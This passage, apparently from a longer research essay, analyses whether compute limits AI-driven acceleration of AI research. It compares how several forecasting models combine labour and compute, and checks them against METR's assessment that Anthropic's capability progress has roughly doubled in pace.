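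Small tests could replace some of the large ones. Greenblatt points out that researchers first demonstrated the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention in runs of around 10^19 FLOP, about ten million times smaller than today's frontier runs. Small tests can be useful even if a method's gain changes with scale, as long as it changes predictably. For example, OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from runs that used a thousandth of the compute.

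Greenblatt acknowledges that these examples are not typical, because advances that large are unusually easy to notice in small tests. Other methods show no benefit at small scale. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that training on human ratings might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Josephson adds that a leading company's "small" experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is a lot of compute by the standards of a few years ago.

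Better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. When efficiency doubles, researchers can train a model of the same ability with half the compute, so they can run twice as many experiments with such models. If the same improvements let the company run twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* (2026) argues that the constant-elasticity form describes how inputs combine at one moment, so a low σ doesn't determine whether accumulated discoveries will make a fixed stock of chips more productive.

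Better software doesn't let researchers run more experiments with the same compute if those experiments have to keep up with the best models. When a company uses its better software to train a more capable model with the same compute, near-frontier experiments take no less compute than before. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

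That argument is suggestive but not decisive, because the leading companies took a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments they could run may have fallen little or not at all. Measurements of efficiency growth are also too noisy to rule out a moderate slowdown. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* draws nearly the opposite lesson from history. Hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, possibly because better hardware lets researchers explore more complex ideas.

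Some improvements need little testing at scale. Researchers can often calculate in advance how much memory a new design will save. They can also improve prompts, fine-tune models for particular tasks, or write scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. One of Forethought's interviewees said that a lack of talent limits fine-tuning more than a lack of compute. Another suggested organizing many AI workers into a bureaucracy that produces better work than any single model could, and training the next model on its output.

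Davidson argues that a shortage of compute would stop progress only if it blocked all of these routes, since researchers would switch to whichever worked best. But producing training data with AI workers also takes a lot of compute, and robotics needs data from the physical world, which accumulates slowly. Methods that need little compute may also run out. One interviewee expected returns to diminish once researchers had used up the readily available improvements, unless compute grew too.

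Even a company with enough chips has to wait for its experiments to finish, and some can't start until others are done. Ho and Whitfill note that the standard growth model leaves out these delays. In that model, an unlimited number of researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes.

### What researchers expect

Forethought held its five interviews in March 2024. The interviewers described a hypothetical company that had replaced every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for a 900-fold increase in labour. The company had enough extra compute to run the copies, and the rest of its compute kept growing at the usual rate.

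Most of the five interviewees said the main limit was the time needed to run experiments, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from 2 to 20 times. With equal weights in the constant-elasticity form, a twofold speed-up corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a twentyfold speed-up to about −0.07. The guesses of five people therefore cover almost the whole range of ρ in dispute. The interviewers also found these researchers through their own professional networks, and thought they best represented researchers who expect fast progress.

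*Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), based on interviews with eight researchers, describes compute as a practical barrier to companies automating AI R&D, because AI agents that run their own experiments might need too much of it.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted a larger set of interviews, with 25 researchers, in August and September 2025. In 10 of the interviews, limited compute came up as a reason for companies to keep their best research models to themselves, since chips used to serve the public can't also be used for research. One participant thought $100,000 of compute might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. All three sets of interviews took place before AI did a large share of research at the leading companies, so the participants were describing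 what they expected to happen.

Greenblatt guesses that algorithmic progress would be about half as fast if a company kept the same human researchers but had a fifth of the compute. In the Cobb–Douglas form, this implies an exponent on compute of 0.43, since 5^0.43 is 2. He derives the same exponent from survey answers collected for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. An exponent of two-thirds, based on spending shares, would make progress 2.9 times slower. The exponents of 0.43 and two-thirds are compatible if λ is about 0.65, because the exponent for the immediate pace of progress is λ times compute's weight.

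Greenblatt guesses that the same fivefold cut in compute would slow progress about 3.5-fold if AI systems did all the research, because the company would lose AI researchers as well as experiments. These guesses are little help in predicting the effect of a thousandfold change in labour.

For the extreme case, Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite limits on compute.

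### Trials and surveys that could settle it

Randomized trials like those that Ho and Whitfill propose could also measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues recommend varying both labour and compute but note that this would be expensive. The differences between teams would also have to be large. With equal weights and fixed compute, more labour would increase the pace of research as follows:

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
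|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.46× |
| 10× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 4.3× |
| 100× | 2.0× | 10× | 30× |

A trial that only doubled the size of teams would have to distinguish a 33 percent gain from a 41 percent one, and differences in luck and skill between teams could easily hide the gap. A hundredfold increase would give a much clearer answer, but no company can hire that many people for a trial.

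Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead, which is cheaper and can be increased a hundredfold by running more agents. The result would apply to AI researchers with the strengths and weaknesses of current models, and might not hold for people or for better models. The company would also need to count the compute that runs the agents separately from the compute the agents use for experiments.

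The cheapest way to gather evidence is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The first two answers would show how much weight to give each input, and the third would show how much is lost when more people and chips work at once. The answers would be little help in estimating σ, which measures how easily researchers and compute can substitute for each other, because few managers could tell a 33 percent gain from a 41 percent one. Questions about ten or a hundred times the labour would distinguish better between values of σ, though managers would be guessing about conditions they have never worked in.

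To resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, a company would have to repeat the trial with larger target models and see whether the teams needed proportionally more compute to make the same progress. A trial or survey at a single scale would not be enough.

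## How do forecasting models combine labour and compute?

Nobody has run the trials that would show how easily labour can replace compute, so forecasters of AI progress have to assume an answer. Four models from 2023 to 2025 use very different assumptions. All four apply Jones's growth equation to software efficiency, but their definitions of research effort differ. If a company doubled its research labour and kept its experiment compute the same, software progress would at first speed up by zero to about 30 percent, depending on the model.

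### Research as a set of tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. Its model has three production functions, for ordinary goods, hardware research and software research. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* lists the inputs to each as capital, labour, effective compute and the level of automation.

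Each kind of work consists of many tasks. When AI takes over half the tasks in software research, the human researchers can move to the other half, putting twice as many people on each task. If AI does its tasks only as fast as people did, research output doubles. If it does them much faster, output rises further, but the human tasks limit the gain. With Davidson's best guess for substitution between tasks (ρ = −0.5), automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by between 1 ÷ (1 − x) and 1 ÷ (1 − x)³. The multiplier is 1.25 to 1.95 for a fifth of the tasks, 2 to 8 for half and 4 to 64 for three-quarters.

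Davidson treats experiment compute in software research like machines in a factory, whose work neither people nor AI can do. A fixed stock of chips therefore limits what even unlimited AI labour can achieve. For hardware research, his "wild guess" was that unlimited AI workers without extra capital would speed it up about 100-fold.

Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubles 1.25 times whenever cumulative research spending doubles. He expected cumulative spending to grow 25 percent a year once companies saw how valuable AI was, so efficiency would grow 31 percent a year and double every 2.2 years. Most measurements at the time showed a doubling every one to two years, but he assumed slower progress to be cautious.

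This caution made Davidson's forecast late, with a median date of 2043 for AI that could do all cognitive work. With newer data on compute and algorithms, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). These earlier dates come from faster growth in the inputs and in efficiency, so they don't test how the model combines labour and compute.

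The model also leaves out training data, delays in deploying AI and the time people need to move to new tasks. Davidson acknowledged these gaps and used his judgement to lengthen his forecast of the transition by about 30 percent. In his sensitivity analysis, the loss from parallel research and the returns to software research had the third and fourth largest effects on the speed of the transition.

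### One research budget

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, doesn't separate labour from compute at all. Its input is total spending on software research:

g_S = θ × spending^0.14 ÷ S^0.32.

To get the exponent on spending, Epoch AI took the λ of about 0.4 that Erdil and colleagues found for the chess program Stockfish and multiplied it by 0.35, on the assumption that a 1 percent rise in spending buys only 0.35 percent more research labour. The other exponent, β, is 0.4 ÷ 1.25, where 1.25 is a rough average of the returns to research in several kinds of software.

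These sources are poorly matched. *GATE* treats the 0.4 as a return to human labour, but Erdil and colleagues estimated it by counting tests of the program rather than people. They also estimated a return of 0.83 for chess, so taking λ from chess and the return from elsewhere gives a lower β than the chess data support.

Dividing 0.14 by 0.32 gives a return to spending of 0.44. In steady growth, a company that triples its spending each year would improve its efficiency only 1.6× a year. Spending would have to grow fivefold a year to sustain the simulation's initial rate, at which efficiency doubles each year. If efficiency really grows 3× a year or more while spending grows three- or fourfold, these parameters are too pessimistic. Without the 0.35 discount, the return would be 1.25, and tripling spending each year would improve efficiency about 4× a year.

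*GATE* also sets a limit on software efficiency, by default 10,000 times its level at the start of 2025. The model multiplies the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the limit that remains, measured on a log scale, so at 100 times the starting level growth is half what it would otherwise be. Epoch AI calls the limit highly speculative and lets users set it anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the starting level. If efficiency grows 10× a year, as Anson Ho guesses, the default limit would reduce the growth rate by a quarter after one year.

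Epoch AI defends the single budget for labour and compute as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI labour separately. Users who think human researchers are a bottleneck can lower the exponent on spending, but this weakens the effect of every dollar, including dollars spent on chips. The adjustment therefore can't represent a company with plenty of AI researchers and too little compute.

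### Experiment compute alone

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how slower growth in compute would affect AI's *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Experiment compute is the only input to research in their model. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

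They assume that the time horizon, Y, depends on effective compute, S × T. If 1 percent more effective compute always lengthens the horizon by γ percent, then

g_Y = γ × (g_T + g_S).

In steady growth with one input, efficiency grows at r times the rate of experiment compute, so g_S = r × g_E. If training compute and experiment compute both grow at the same rate, g_C, this becomes

g_Y = γ × (1 + r) × g_C.

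Since γ and r are constants, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454. With an r of 0.95 and compute growing 3.9× a year (a log rate of 1.36), the horizon grows at a log rate of 0.454 × 1.95 × 1.36 = 1.20 a year, so it doubles every seven months. If compute grows at half that log rate, the horizon doubles every 14 months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of 167 hours, a working month, would then take 8.5 years instead of just over four.

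Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. AI would complete half of all one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay for 80 percent reliability on such tasks is seven years, because that milestone comes later and more of the time before it falls in the slow period.

The derivation holds only if γ stays constant as compute grows. To check this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms barely change. One shared slope explained 91 percent of the variation in log horizons within families, or 95 percent after correcting for how each model divided its compute between size and data. But two families are a small sample, and the relationship flattened somewhat at the top of the range. Allowing for that flattening lengthens the delays,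 from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

The halving would also take time. Slower growth in training compute affects the horizon directly, but efficiency growth adjusts at a rate of λ × g_E, where g_E is the annual log growth rate of experiment compute. Whitfill and colleagues say half of this adjustment takes months. But if λ is 0.39, as in chess, and g_E is 0.68, it takes 2.6 years.

They chose a single input because it was plausible and kept the formula simple, and they acknowledge that this choice rules out self-sustaining acceleration. In an appendix, they add labour in the Cobb–Douglas form. Halving compute growth while staff keeps growing 1.6× a year then reduces horizon growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 percent in the single-input model. If staff growth halves too, the reduction is 50 percent again. They think staff growth could plausibly slow with compute growth because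 the same investment pays for both.

The 45 percent figure seems to use the wrong exponent for labour. The appendix sets it at 0.67 and cites Ho and Whitfill, but they assigned two-thirds to compute. With labour at one-third and compute growing 3.9× a year, the reduction in horizon growth is 47 percent. Human labour has little effect on this result because it grows slowly. If AI systems made research labour grow tenfold a year, the same cut in compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 38 percent.

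### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, released the most detailed of the four models in December 2025. It separates writing the code for experiments from choosing which experiments to run. At each moment, the calculation has these steps:

1. Divide the company's compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and running AI coders.
2. Find the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.
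3. Combine human and AI work on all coding tasks. With a ρ of −2, more work on one task hardly makes up for too little on another.
4. Take the square root of the result, because many coders working at once add less than the same work done in sequence. Four times as many coders count as twice as much labour.
5. Combine this labour with experiment compute to get *experiment throughput*, the amount of experimental work the company completes in a given time.
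6. Multiply throughput by *research taste*, the value gained per experiment, to get research effort.
7. Use the growth equation to find the increase in software efficiency, multiply efficiency by training compute and return to step 2.

In symbols, steps 4 to 7 are

X = (w × (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ)^(1/ρ),

R = taste × X,

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β).

X is experiment throughput, L is combined coding labour and w is the weight on compute. The median ρ of −0.155 gives an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.87, so labour and compute are slight complements.

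The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The values that determine how labour and compute combine are mostly guesses:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between labour and compute | ρ = −0.155 | Guesses about research with much less compute or unlimited coders |
| Speed of progress with unlimited coders | 2× to 201× today's (90% interval) | Guess |
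| Taste of the best researchers (top 0.1%) | 3.7× the median researcher's | Estimate; a 12-person survey supports the shape of the distribution |
| Growth of AI's research taste | 0.248 doublings per doubling of effective compute | How quickly AI passed through the human range on various measures |
| Effective compute at which AI does all coding | Varies widely | Trend in time horizons, plus a guess about the horizon needed |

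The interval for the speed-up from unlimited coders runs from 2× to 201×, which is wide enough to allow either a severe shortage of compute or almost no shortage. Its midpoint on a log scale is 20×. With a ρ of −0.155, this midpoint implies a weight of 0.63 on compute and 0.37 on labour. Doubling coding labour then raises throughput by 13 percent, doubling experiment compute raises it by 32 percent, and doubling both raises it by 51 percent. Doubling labour alone would add 3 percent at the low end of the interval and 21 percent at the high end.

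Better research taste can compensate for limited throughput because it makes each experiment more valuable. In the model, AI replaces the researchers whose taste it exceeds, and the company's taste is the average taste of everyone who remains. This average therefore rises slowly while AI replaces only the weakest researchers, and faster once AI's taste exceeds that of most researchers.

Improvements in AI's taste can keep progress accelerating on their own only if they outpace the rising difficulty of further efficiency gains. In the median case, β is 0.315, so each doubling of efficiency makes further growth harder by a factor of 2^0.315, but it improves AI's taste by a factor of only 2^0.248. Without extra coding labour or compute, each doubling of research speed therefore takes about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, which use other parameter values, each doubling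 takes less time than the last.

### What changed after *AI 2027*

The model behind *AI 2027* treated labour as the only input to software progress. With median parameters, it gave January 2027 as the date of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do the work of a company's coders if they were all as good as its best one, 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous. The new model gives December 2031. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

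| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone, partly from diminishing returns | 2 years |
| Experiment compute added as an input | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The developers had unknowingly assumed that software progress never gets harder. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, efficiency that would have tripled each year would instead grow ninefold a year, reaching 729 times its starting level after three years. With λ and β both equal to 1, it would reach only 53 times its starting level.

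The old model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before reaching the milestone. A bug in the calculation caused about half of this error, and an optimistic interpolation method caused the rest. The one-year delay from adding experiment compute is large for a single input, but it depends on guesses about how much a lack of chips slows research.

### Too many parameters?

Thomas Kwa criticized the AI Futures Model's complexity in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note for METR, the research group that measures AI time horizons. He counted 33 parameters. One of them, which determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the predicted date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to estimate this parameter well.

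Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and combines labour and compute in the Cobb–Douglas form:

dS/dt = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β).

Here L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do and C is compute. Dividing by 1 − f represents people concentrating on the remaining tasks, as in the lower bound of Davidson's model. The model has no separate term for research taste. Its median date for AI doing 99 percent of AI research is mid-2032.

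Eli Lifland, one of the developers of the AI Futures Model, told Kwa that they avoided Cobb–Douglas because it implies that unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress even with a fixed number of researchers. Kwa doesn't find this so implausible and points out that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period that matters. For small changes, the choice of function makes little difference. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, doubling labour speeds up progress by 16 percent, compared with 13 percent in the AI Futures Model.

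The two models' similar dates are weak evidence for either model, because Kwa took the parameter ranges partly from other forecasts and from asking around. Kwa would like to test the simpler model against earlier years but thinks this probably isn't feasible, since AI did very little AI research before 2025.

Critics have also objected that the AI Futures Model fixes how a company divides its compute, when a real company would move chips to wherever they were most useful. Its developers considered allowing this but judged that it would complicate the calculation and probably matter less than other improvements. Critics also argue that a few exceptional researchers can set a whole company's direction, so using average taste understates their influence. The developers agreed and said they had run out of time to change it.

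Lifland adds that a company with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs less compute. The model leaves this out, which is one reason he expects faster progress after coding automation than his simulations show. He moved the model's median date for coding automation later to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of data.

### The August 2026 revisions

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to the problem with time horizons by adding two other ways to estimate when AI will do all of a company's coding. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers work with AI.

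In the simplest version of the uplift method, the extra speed (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2× in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for the extra speed, and an uplift of 20× when AI can do all the coding. The extra speed has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast date for AI doing all the coding is May 2028.

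All three methods gave similar dates in the full model, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Assuming companies went as fast as they technically could, Kokotajlo's overall median for full coding automation was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

They also changed the model so that a software improvement helps only after the company has trained a new AI with it. This makes very fast acceleration less likely, because even a thousandfold increase in research labour can't remove the wait for a training run. Apart from minor adjustments to research taste, the other main revisions affect when AI can do the coding, not how coding labour and compute combine.

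### Doubling labour with compute fixed

If a company doubled its research labour overnight, by hiring or with AI, while its experiment compute continued on its previous path, progress would not change in the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues. In their version with labour, if labour has a weight of one-third and nothing is lost from parallel work, the doubling would speed up progress by 26 percent at first and eventually make efficiency 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

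Davidson's model uses a weight for labour and a limit on what labour can do alone. If the weight is one-third and the limit is 100-fold, as he guessed for hardware research, progress speeds up by 25 percent, again before accounting for any loss from parallel work. Efficiency ends up 33 percent higher than it otherwise would.

In *GATE*, extra labour first has to be converted into spending. If pay is a third of research spending, doubling labour raises spending by a third and speeds up progress by 4 percent. But Epoch AI estimated the initial budget by multiplying 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each, so pay is the whole budget in the model, and doubling labour speeds up progress by 10 percent. Even this may be too low, because the 0.35 discount assumes that most of the extra money doesn't become extra labour. If labour doubles, the exponent should be 0.4 and the speed-up 32 percent.

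The last column shows the initial pace with a thousand times the labour instead:

| Model | Initial pace, 2× labour | Eventual efficiency, 2× labour | Initial pace, 1,000× labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1.25× | 1.33× | 6.5× |
| *GATE* | 1.04× to 1.32× | 1.13× to 2.4× | 2.3× to 16× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, compute only | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, labour added | 1.26× | 1.25× | 10× |
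| AI Futures Project, coding labour only | 1.13× | 1.5× | 2.9× |

The AI Futures Model gives a smaller speed-up than Davidson's model. Its eventual gain is larger because its β is low, which means that progress gets harder slowly and the effect of a small permanent increase in effort has a long time to accumulate. The 1.5× figure also leaves out the feedback from better software to better AI researchers. If AI supplied all the research taste, the same 13 percent increase in throughput would eventually produce a more than sixfold gain in the median case, though closing half the gap would take about nine years at growth of 3× a year.

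The models disagree much more when labour increases a thousandfold. In the AI Futures Model, a thousand times as many coders count as only 32 times as much labour, and compute limits what they can do. Speeding up progress tenfold with coders alone would take nearly two billion times as many. But progress would be about ten times as fast if the company had a thousand times the coding labour and all its researchers had the research taste of its best one. A forecaster using this model therefore needs to know whether AI can choose experiments well. Research taste isn't a separate input in the other three models.

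## What has AI research labour shown about the models?

Until 2025, AI companies added research labour almost entirely by hiring people. AI systems have since supplied a large amount of extra labour within months, without a matching jump in staff or chips. This unplanned change is the closest thing so far to the trials that forecasters have asked for. At Anthropic, which an outside group has examined closely, capabilities have been improving about twice as fast as before. This is hard to reconcile with models in which only compute limits research, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

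### How much of the research AI does

Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, up from 8 times in the second quarter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls even the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

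In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Tadepalli, two researchers, Favaro and Wright, divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took and judged how far AI had automated it. They published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell which tasks Claude has taken over.

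According to OpenAI, the share of its research compute that goes to internal coding inference rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but it could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent or from 0.5 to 50 percent, which would have very different effects on total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that inference was still a small part of research spending, but they had no data on it.

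Anthropic staff have also estimated how much faster AI makes them, reporting about 4× in April 2026, when the company described its Claude Mythos Preview model, and about 12× by the autumn. METR, which measures AI time horizons, got answers of 1.4× to 2× from a wider survey of technical workers. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

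The question is also easy to misread. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets a 4× gain to mean that the company would do equally well if it lost its AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Mythos Preview was that useful.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

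The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October, doing work equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models for the work.

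The main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

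Much of the evidence for a lasting change comes from unreleased models. A single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after, could explain the data from released models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models make this explanation hard to maintain. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from 1.7× to 1.9×. But the jump may still explain part of the doubling. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast also fits the data well.

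METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, so the 80 percent applies only to the current pace. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

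Readers have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

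### Why 45 times the code did not mean 45 times the progress

Writing code is only part of research. Suppose it took 40 percent of a researcher's time before AI, and AI now does it 45 times as fast. The same work then takes 0.6 + 0.4 ÷ 45 = 0.61 of the original time, so the researcher does 1.64 times as much. With a labour exponent of one-third and fixed experiment compute, that raises research effort by a factor of 1.64^(1/3), or 1.18. Software progress speeds up by the same factor if nothing is lost from parallel work.

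METR measured overall capability, which rises with larger training runs as well as with software efficiency. In Ho and colleagues' data, software supplied 54 percent of the growth in effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, an 18 percent gain in software progress therefore speeds up overall progress by only about 10 percent.

Faster coding alone therefore can't explain METR's result. The same calculation can be run backwards to find how much labour AI must have added. If software progress had sped up by 1.7×, a labour exponent of one-third would imply 1.7³, or about five times the effective labour. But if overall progress is 1.7 times as fast and only software has sped up, then

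software pace = 1 + (1.7 − 1) ÷ 0.54 = 2.3,

and the company needs 2.3³, or about 12 times the labour. The rows below use METR's range of 1.3 to 3, with AI credited for 80 percent of the extra speed in each case.

| AI's effect on overall pace | Effect on software pace | Labour needed, exponent 1/2 | Labour needed, exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | 1.4× | 2.1× | 3.0× |
| 1.7× | 2.3× | 5.3× | 12× |
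| 2.6× | 4.0× | 16× | 62× |

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation, treating labour and compute as equally important. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates that doubling the overall pace would at first take 4 to 9 times the labour. That multiple then grows, because faster progress uses up easy improvements sooner while the human workforce keeps growing at its old rate. Her rough figure for today is 10×, which she notes agrees well with the staff's estimate of 12×.

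The growth in the labour requirement depends on β, the rate at which improvements get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency had been growing 6× a year and has now grown at 2.3 times that pace for six months. It is then about three times as high as it would have been at the old pace. With the AI Futures Model's median β of 0.315, holding the faster pace takes 1.4 times as much research effort as at the start. The requirement therefore doubles from 5.3 to about 11 times the labour if the labour exponent is one-half, and triples from 12 to about 36 times if it is one-third.

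The agreement with the staff's estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, since it depends on giving labour a weight of one-half. A 12-fold gain is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure of 26 percent for the share of research that Claude leads. Even if that share now took people no time, a 12-fold gain would require them to do the other 74 percent about nine times as fast as before. Either AI speeds up nearly everything researchers do, including the work they still lead, or the staff's estimate is too high.

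### Which models fit?

In the basic model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute is the only input to research, so extra labour should have had no effect. The result also tests σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The table shows how much labour would make software progress 2.3 times as fast with compute on its old path:

| σ | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, compute weighted two-thirds |
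|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3× | 12× |
| 0.83 | 6.2× | 22× |
| 0.71 | 8.0× | 110× |
| 0.5 | Impossible | Impossible |

If METR's central figures are right, σ is above 0.5, and probably well above 0.71 if compute should have the larger weight. With equal weights, though, a σ of 0.71 requires only an eightfold increase in labour, which is less than the staff report. A σ of 0.71 would still cap software progress at 5.7 times its old pace, so there could soon be a severe shortage of compute. If AI has raised the pace of software progress only 1.4-fold, the bottom of METR's range, σ could even be 0.5.

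Tom Davidson, who had argued that compute would probably not stop an acceleration in its early stages, draws much the same conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He writes that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out strong bottleneck views but not later bottlenecks, which he always found more plausible. He also points out that Anthropic's training compute was still growing. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether progress would slow if researchers could no longer use methods that work only at larger scales.

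### When would the acceleration sustain itself?

Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up through AI's own research while human labour and compute stay fixed. The condition for this follows from the growth equation,

g_S = θ × R^λ ÷ S^β.

Suppose software efficiency, S, rises by 1 percent. This makes further improvements harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. It also makes AI more capable, which adds to research effort, R. Two numbers determine how much:

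- m is the number of points that a capability index gains when ln S rises by 1.
- u is the rise in ln R for each point on the index.

A 1 percent rise in S then raises R by m × u percent, and this raises the growth rate by λ × m × u percent. Growth speeds up if the gain exceeds the loss, so λ × m × u must be greater than β. Dividing by β gives

r × m × u > 1,

where r is the returns to research effort, λ ÷ β.

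Cunningham and colleagues estimated the values in this condition in September 2026. They set r to 1, assuming that software efficiency, staff and experiment compute had all tripled each year. From Epoch AI's data, they got an m of about 6.5 points. Progress is then self-sustaining if u is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, meaning each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

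To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If engineers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point multiplied productivity by 4^(1/16), a gain of about 9 percent. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

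The 9 percent is also generous because it assumes that research effort grows as much as labour does. With a labour exponent of one-third, four times the labour raises effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 percent per point. However, the threshold depends on r, and it falls to just under 8 percent if r is 2, the value that efficiency growth of 10× a year would imply.

A second way to estimate u is from spending. Suppose each index point multiplies the effective number of AI researchers by e^γ, so that using a better model is equivalent to running more copies of the old one. Then u, the rise in research effort per point, is γ multiplied by inference compute's share of research spending. A 2023 study of how developers trade training compute for inference compute implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, u would reach 0.15 only if inference took half of the research budget. The estimate of γ is old and combines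 two studies of different tasks, but it suggests why OpenAI's 100-fold rise could matter so much. If inference has gone from a trivial share of research spending to a large one, u has risen in proportion.

### Does METR's finding change the calculation?

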